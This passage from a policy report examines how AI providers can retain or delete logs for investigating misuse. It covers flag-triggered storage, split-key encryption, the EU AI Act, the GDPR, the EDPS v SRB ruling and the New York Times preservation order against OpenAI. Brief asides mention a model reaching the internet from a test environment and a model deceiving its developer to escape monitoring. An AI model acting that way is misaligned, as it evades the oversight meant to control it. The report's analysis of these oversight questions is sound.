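| Text after a flag | About 440 | About 2 | Under 6 million |
| Text after a flag, plus a one-day buffer | About 490 | About 3 | Under 16 million |

Flag-triggered storage preserves more evidence about a careless attacker than the 30-day rule does, and it holds about a fiftieth as much text, which allows the longer retention period. It preserves almost nothing about a careful attacker, whose accounts each have only a 0.1% chance of being flagged each day. It also misses harms that no check looks for. In April, Anthropic had no real-time check for a model reaching the internet from a test environment, so that would not have triggered storage.

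At any time, the provider would be retaining text from innocent customers, about 420 ordinary accounts and nearly all of the 200 security firms. These customers asked for deletion, and their text may be unusually sensitive. The provider also has to decide whether to tell customers when it starts retaining their text. Telling them would warn the guilty ones, but if the provider doesn't, no customer can know whether the promise of deletion still applies to it. The contract should at least state what triggers retention, how long it lasts and who may read the text.

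### Short buffers and split keys

A short encrypted buffer lets the provider recover text from before a flag. The provider encrypts each account's text with a fresh key every day and destroys the key 24 hours after the day ends, unless a check has flagged the account. This preserves account 48210's text from the day it first reaches the threshold. At about 12 kilobytes per exchange, a day's traffic takes up only 120 gigabytes.

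But a buffer is still storage, so the provider could no longer say that it stores nothing after processing a request. Anyone who steals both the text and the keys can read it, and a court can order the provider to stop destroying keys. A one-day buffer is also useless if the first warning comes from a victim like the retailer, which took 25 days to report the break-in. A longer buffer brings back most of the risk of ordinary storage, unless the provider needs another party to open it.

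The provider can arrange this by splitting each key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, any two of three parties can rebuild a key, but one party alone learns nothing about it. Suppose the key is the number 7:

1. The encryption software picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line y = 7 + 5x.
2. It computes three points on the line: y = 12 at x = 1, y = 17 at x = 2 and y = 22 at x = 3.
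3. It gives one point each to the provider, the customer and an independent trustee, then erases the key and the slope.
4. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key at x = 0, where y = 7.

Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, each with a different value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, because with ordinary numbers a point could reveal something about the size of the key.

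The trustee can open the records with the provider if the customer refuses to cooperate, or with the customer if the provider would rather hide its own failure. With a separate key for each account and day, opening account 48210's records for 3 December exposes about 100 requests and nobody else's text. When the retention period ends, at least two parties have to destroy their shares, so that the records stay closed even if one party forgets.

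The trustee is the weak point. It could conspire with the provider, or receive a court order at the same time as the provider. It also has to judge each request, which might take days, so the arrangement suits investigations but not urgent threats. A narrow written rule would help, such as one that lets the trustee agree only when somebody has reported a specific harm and the log links it to a specific account. The customer also has to trust that the software erased the key and kept no other copy of the text, and sealed hardware is needed to ensure this.

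Split keys work well for finding out what a known account did, but they make it hard to discover what else happened. In a search like the one Anthropic ran in July, the provider and the trustee would have to open 100,000 accounts to look for other victims, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the keys. Sealed software could instead open all the records and release only the matches, but the privacy of every customer's text would then depend on that software and on who chooses the search.

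### Asking the customer or the victim for a copy

The easiest remedy is to ask the people who still have the records. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for diagnostic information, either in advance or when an incident happens, as many software companies do. Even a provider that stores all content needs to ask users about incidents involving agents, because the user may be the only one who knows which permissions the agent had or which programs were installed on the computer. The provider can use the commitment in the log to check that a customer's copy of the conversation is complete and unaltered.

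Speed matters more than completeness at first. When the retailer calls on 28 December, the customer's own store is about to delete the conversations from 28 November, so the provider should immediately ask the customer to preserve everything from account 48210 and explain later. It should send the request to at least two people at the company, in case one is the employee responsible. If the customer itself is guilty, it may still use the warning to delete its records.

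Victims hold different evidence. The retailer may have its server logs and the programs the intruder left behind, and in an attack like EchoLeak the victim still has the malicious email. These records show what happened to the victim but not how much the model contributed, since an intruder could have written the same program without help. Victims keep this evidence only if they know they should, and the dentist's server may overwrite its logs before anyone calls.

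The police can sometimes get a copy without anyone's consent. In the Tumbler Ridge investigation, they reviewed the content of electronic devices and the shooter's online activity, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). A seized laptop might contain conversations the provider deleted. But the police have to know whose laptop to seize, and in a case like the retailer's, they may only be able to find that out from the provider's log.

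## Setting retention periods under the law

The retailer took 25 days to report its break-in, and a provider can search a log only if it hasn't been deleted. Three kinds of law affect how long providers keep logs. Some laws require companies to keep certain records, data protection law requires them to delete personal data they no longer need, and courts and regulators can order them to keep or hand over records they had planned to delete.

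### What the EU AI Act requires in a log

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or prices life insurance. *Article 12*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires these systems to be able to record "events" automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people notice risks and monitor the system in use.

The article does not generally require logs to include prompts or answers. It requires them to include input data only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, such as face recognition on street cameras. These must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. Some compliance guides, such as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, present that list as the minimum for every high-risk system, but the article does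 not support this.

Most high-risk systems can therefore have a content-free log, as long as it serves the article's purposes. A log of only times and lengths would not show that a hiring tool had started rejecting everyone over 50. The maker would need to record at least the tool's decisions, and perhaps the facts behind them.

Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires the maker of a high-risk system to keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original Act, puts the same duty on organisations that use the system. Data protection law can shorten either period.

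If an insurer builds a pricing tool on the invented provider's model, the insurer is the tool's maker and must keep the tool's logs. It can record the events in its own software, so it can still comply if the provider has zero data retention (ZDR). The provider's misuse log may not meet this requirement, because it was designed for other purposes.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

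### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, ten if somebody has died, and two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Until they tell the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find later, so they need to keep the version that was running.

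The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. The 2026 changes left that date in place but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so in practice the duty should begin in December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the reporting guidance as a draft.

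Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. A voluntary EU code of practice sets out the details. Companies that follow it update the authorities every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They also keep their documents about the incident for at least five years, but this doesn't extend to all customer traffic.

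California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for reporting safety incidents but no retention period for conversations. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature amended in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

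Both laws target catastrophes. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the attacks from account 48210 would fall far short of that. California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and a developer could hardly prove deception without a transcript.

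US law requires providers to report to NCMEC any child abuse images they find, though they have no duty to search for them. Providers must also preserve the reported content for a year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act of 2024.

### Deletion under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, allows companies to use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Under another principle, storage limitation, they may not keep the data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The law sets no general time limit, so each company has to choose a retention period and be able to justify it.

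The provider could measure how long victims take to report misuse and set its retention period accordingly, because "we might need it one day" is a poor justification. If nine in ten reports arrived within 90 days, the provider would have a good argument for keeping network addresses that long and a much weaker one for keeping them for three years.

The provider also has to work out who sets the retention period. When it answers prompts for an insurer, it usually acts on the insurer's instructions, and the insurer decides how long to keep the text. If the provider keeps a log to protect its own service, it generally decides the purpose itself, so it needs its own legal basis, usually a legitimate interest in security that outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

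These rules apply only to personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable person. Facts about a company are not personal data, but a business account's log often contains facts about its employees. A coded network address might be traceable to one person, and a "self-harm" label on an account with a single user may count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

### When coded data count as personal

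In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on the effect of pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the list that linked codes to people. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

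The court made three points that matter for logs:

1. A person's opinion relates to that person, so the comments were personal data in the SRB's hands.
2. Coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte.
3. The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on what the SRB knew when it collected them. It had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

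The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. The ruling is narrower than the draft guidelines adopted that January by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The guidelines treated coded data as personal whenever someone could link them to a person, even if different parties held the data and the list matching codes to people.

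Hashes need particular care because people can often reverse them by trying every likely input, as the EDPS and Spain's data protection authority warned in a 2019 paper. An attacker could do this with the insurer's ten-digit policy numbers. The table applies the ruling and this guidance to items the invented provider might store, though borderline cases would depend on the facts.

| Item | For the provider | For an outsider who receives only this item |
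|---|---|---|
| Network address, coded with a secret key | Personal data if it can lead to an individual, at least while the provider has the key | Probably not personal, if nothing else identifies the user |
| Plain hash of a phone number | Personal data | Personal data, because the outsider can try every number |
| Score or label linked to one user | Personal data, even if the score is wrong | Depends on whether the account number identifies anyone |
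| Commitment to a deleted prompt | Probably personal while it is attached to a user's entry | Probably not, without the text and the random value |
| Monthly count with strong differential privacy | Not personal | Not personal |

The ruling therefore helps a provider share coded logs with researchers more than it helps the provider keep them. The provider normally knows who its customers are and can match its codes to them, so it should treat account-level entries as personal data and give them an expiry date.

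### The New York Times order

A court can suspend a deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. OpenAI was deleting some of the conversations that might show this. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." until further notice.

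According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and business customers who used the API without zero data retention (ZDR). It included chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or ZDR customers. OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve for ZDR customers.

Days later, Wang refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The two sides then negotiated an end to the order, which the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

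OpenAI's duty to set aside new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The company still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where the GDPR or similar laws apply. It also had to keep saving new chats from accounts linked to 89 websites that the news publishers had named.

The publishers had asked to see 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million, with identifying details removed, as a first step. OpenAI (2025) proposed searching for relevant chats and handing over only those. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

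OpenAI's first delivery contained over 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at more than a thousand per log and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

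The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the original order. In July, the Times and the other news publishers in the case asked for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after May 2025 and had to replace over a million of the 20 million selected. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI replied that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practice.

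In September, both sides asked Stein to decide the main copyright questions without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) described the 56 outside briefs Stein had accepted.

### Privacy against evidence

OpenAI called the preservation order an overreach based on speculation. Hundreds of millions of users had no part in the dispute, and many had deleted chats because the chats contained something private. Removing names only partly protects these users, and stored chats can be stolen or sought in later lawsuits.

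Only OpenAI had the evidence the publishers needed. If a company can delete the records that would show whether it broke the law, people it has harmed may never be able to prove their case. The publishers also had reason not to leave the search to OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tool for searching its chats when it was already running such searches.

Whether a smaller sample is a good compromise depends on how rare the evidence is. According to PPC Land, OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a sample of one million would contain about one on average, with a 30% chance of containing none. The publishers dispute that the 20 million chats were representative, so the true rate may be higher.

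Still, the order required OpenAI to keep more chats than were needed to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles. OpenAI could have set aside a random sample of new chats each day, under the court's supervision, and deleted the rest on schedule. The sample would not have preserved every instance of copying.

A content-free log would have been nearly useless to the publishers, because nobody can tell from a time, a length and a cyberattack score whether an answer repeated a news article. A provider that expected such a claim could check each answer for copied passages before deleting it and log the result. But the claimant would have to trust the check, and the log would have no results from before the checks began.

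### Whether a court could reach a customer's log

In US civil cases, each side can demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control". The News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI denied having possession, custody, or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs. A provider would have a stronger basis for the same denial if the conversations were stored in the customer's own cloud account.

Storing records with the customer might not put them outside OpenAI's legal control. Federal courts in New York have often treated a company as controlling documents if it has the practical ability to obtain them. In OpenAI's customer-held system, OpenAI keeps an index of the records, holds a key and runs software that reads them. Its rules also forbid the customer from deleting them early. A litigant could argue that this amounts to control. The argument is weaker if only the customer holds the keys and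 can shut the software out. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed the question.

A litigant can also demand the records directly from the customer. This works well if the litigant already knows which customer matters, as the retailer would after the provider identified account 48210. Collecting evidence in bulk this way is hard. To get 20 million conversations, a litigant might have to demand 200 from each of the invented provider's 100,000 customers, and every one could object. Keeping logs with customers therefore protects bystanders from mass disclosure, while courts can still order individual customers to hand over their logs.

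A court might order an AI provider to save user data even if the provider has promised zero data retention (ZDR). In a 2007 copyright case, *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to start saving user data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. An AI provider would argue that its burden was far greater than TorrentSpy's and that hospitals and law firms had relied on its promise not to keep their data.

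Regulators have comparable powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to order some companies to keep any data it considers necessary to check that they comply with the AI Act. This power covers AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms. The EU's 2026 regulation does not exempt data that the company had promised to delete.

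### A retention schedule for the invented provider

The schedule below illustrates how the provider might combine these rules and is not legal advice. It assumes that the provider has customers in the EU and the United States, stores no ordinary content and does not itself sell a high-risk system. The law fixes only the retention period for abuse images, so the provider would have to choose and justify the others.

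| Field | Kept for | Legal reason | What a court order could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and time | 6 months | Legitimate interest in tracing misuse that victims report late | The provider keeps them until the case ends |
| Coded network address | 90 days | The same interest, but a shorter period because it can point to one employee | The provider must also keep the secret key |
| Lengths and tools | 90 days | Useful for finding patterns, but more revealing as they build up | The provider keeps them, perhaps only for named accounts |
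| Label and score, nothing found | 30 days | Needed briefly to test the check | The provider keeps them as evidence of what the check missed |
| Label and score, flagged | 6 months | Needed for appeals; may be sensitive | The provider discloses them, perhaps without account numbers |
| Versions and action | 6 months; old software for 5 years | Needed to explain decisions and investigate incidents | The provider reruns an old version for an expert |
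| Commitment | 6 months | Needed to settle disputes about the text | The customer has to produce the matching text |
| Prompt and answer | Not stored | Contract with the customer; data minimisation | The provider starts storing future text, if the court goes that far |
| Reported abuse image | 1 year after the report | US preservation law | The provider keeps it longer |

The provider also needs a legal hold, a way to pause the schedule. Without one, the schedule would delete the network code from 3 December 2026 on 3 March 2027 and the rest of the entry on 3 June, six months before the dispute over account 48210 reaches court. When the retailer calls on 28 December, the provider should stop deleting that account's entries. The GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims, but the hold should cover only the relevant accounts and end with the dispute.

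An order as broad as the one in 2025 would affect every account. If the provider stored all content for 30 days, it would hold 300 million exchanges when the order took effect and 1.66 billion after 136 days. Under this schedule, it would add a similar number of log entries each month but no ordinary text, unless the court ordered it to start recording that text.

Because fields are deleted at different times, the provider should hash each field of an entry in the tamper-evident log separately, with its own random value, and combine those hashes into the hash of the entry. If the provider hashed the entry as a whole, nobody could check it against the published root after the network code was deleted. When a field expires, the provider erases the field and its random value but keeps the hash, so an auditor can still verify the remaining fields. Backups have to follow the same schedule, or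 they will still contain the deleted fields.
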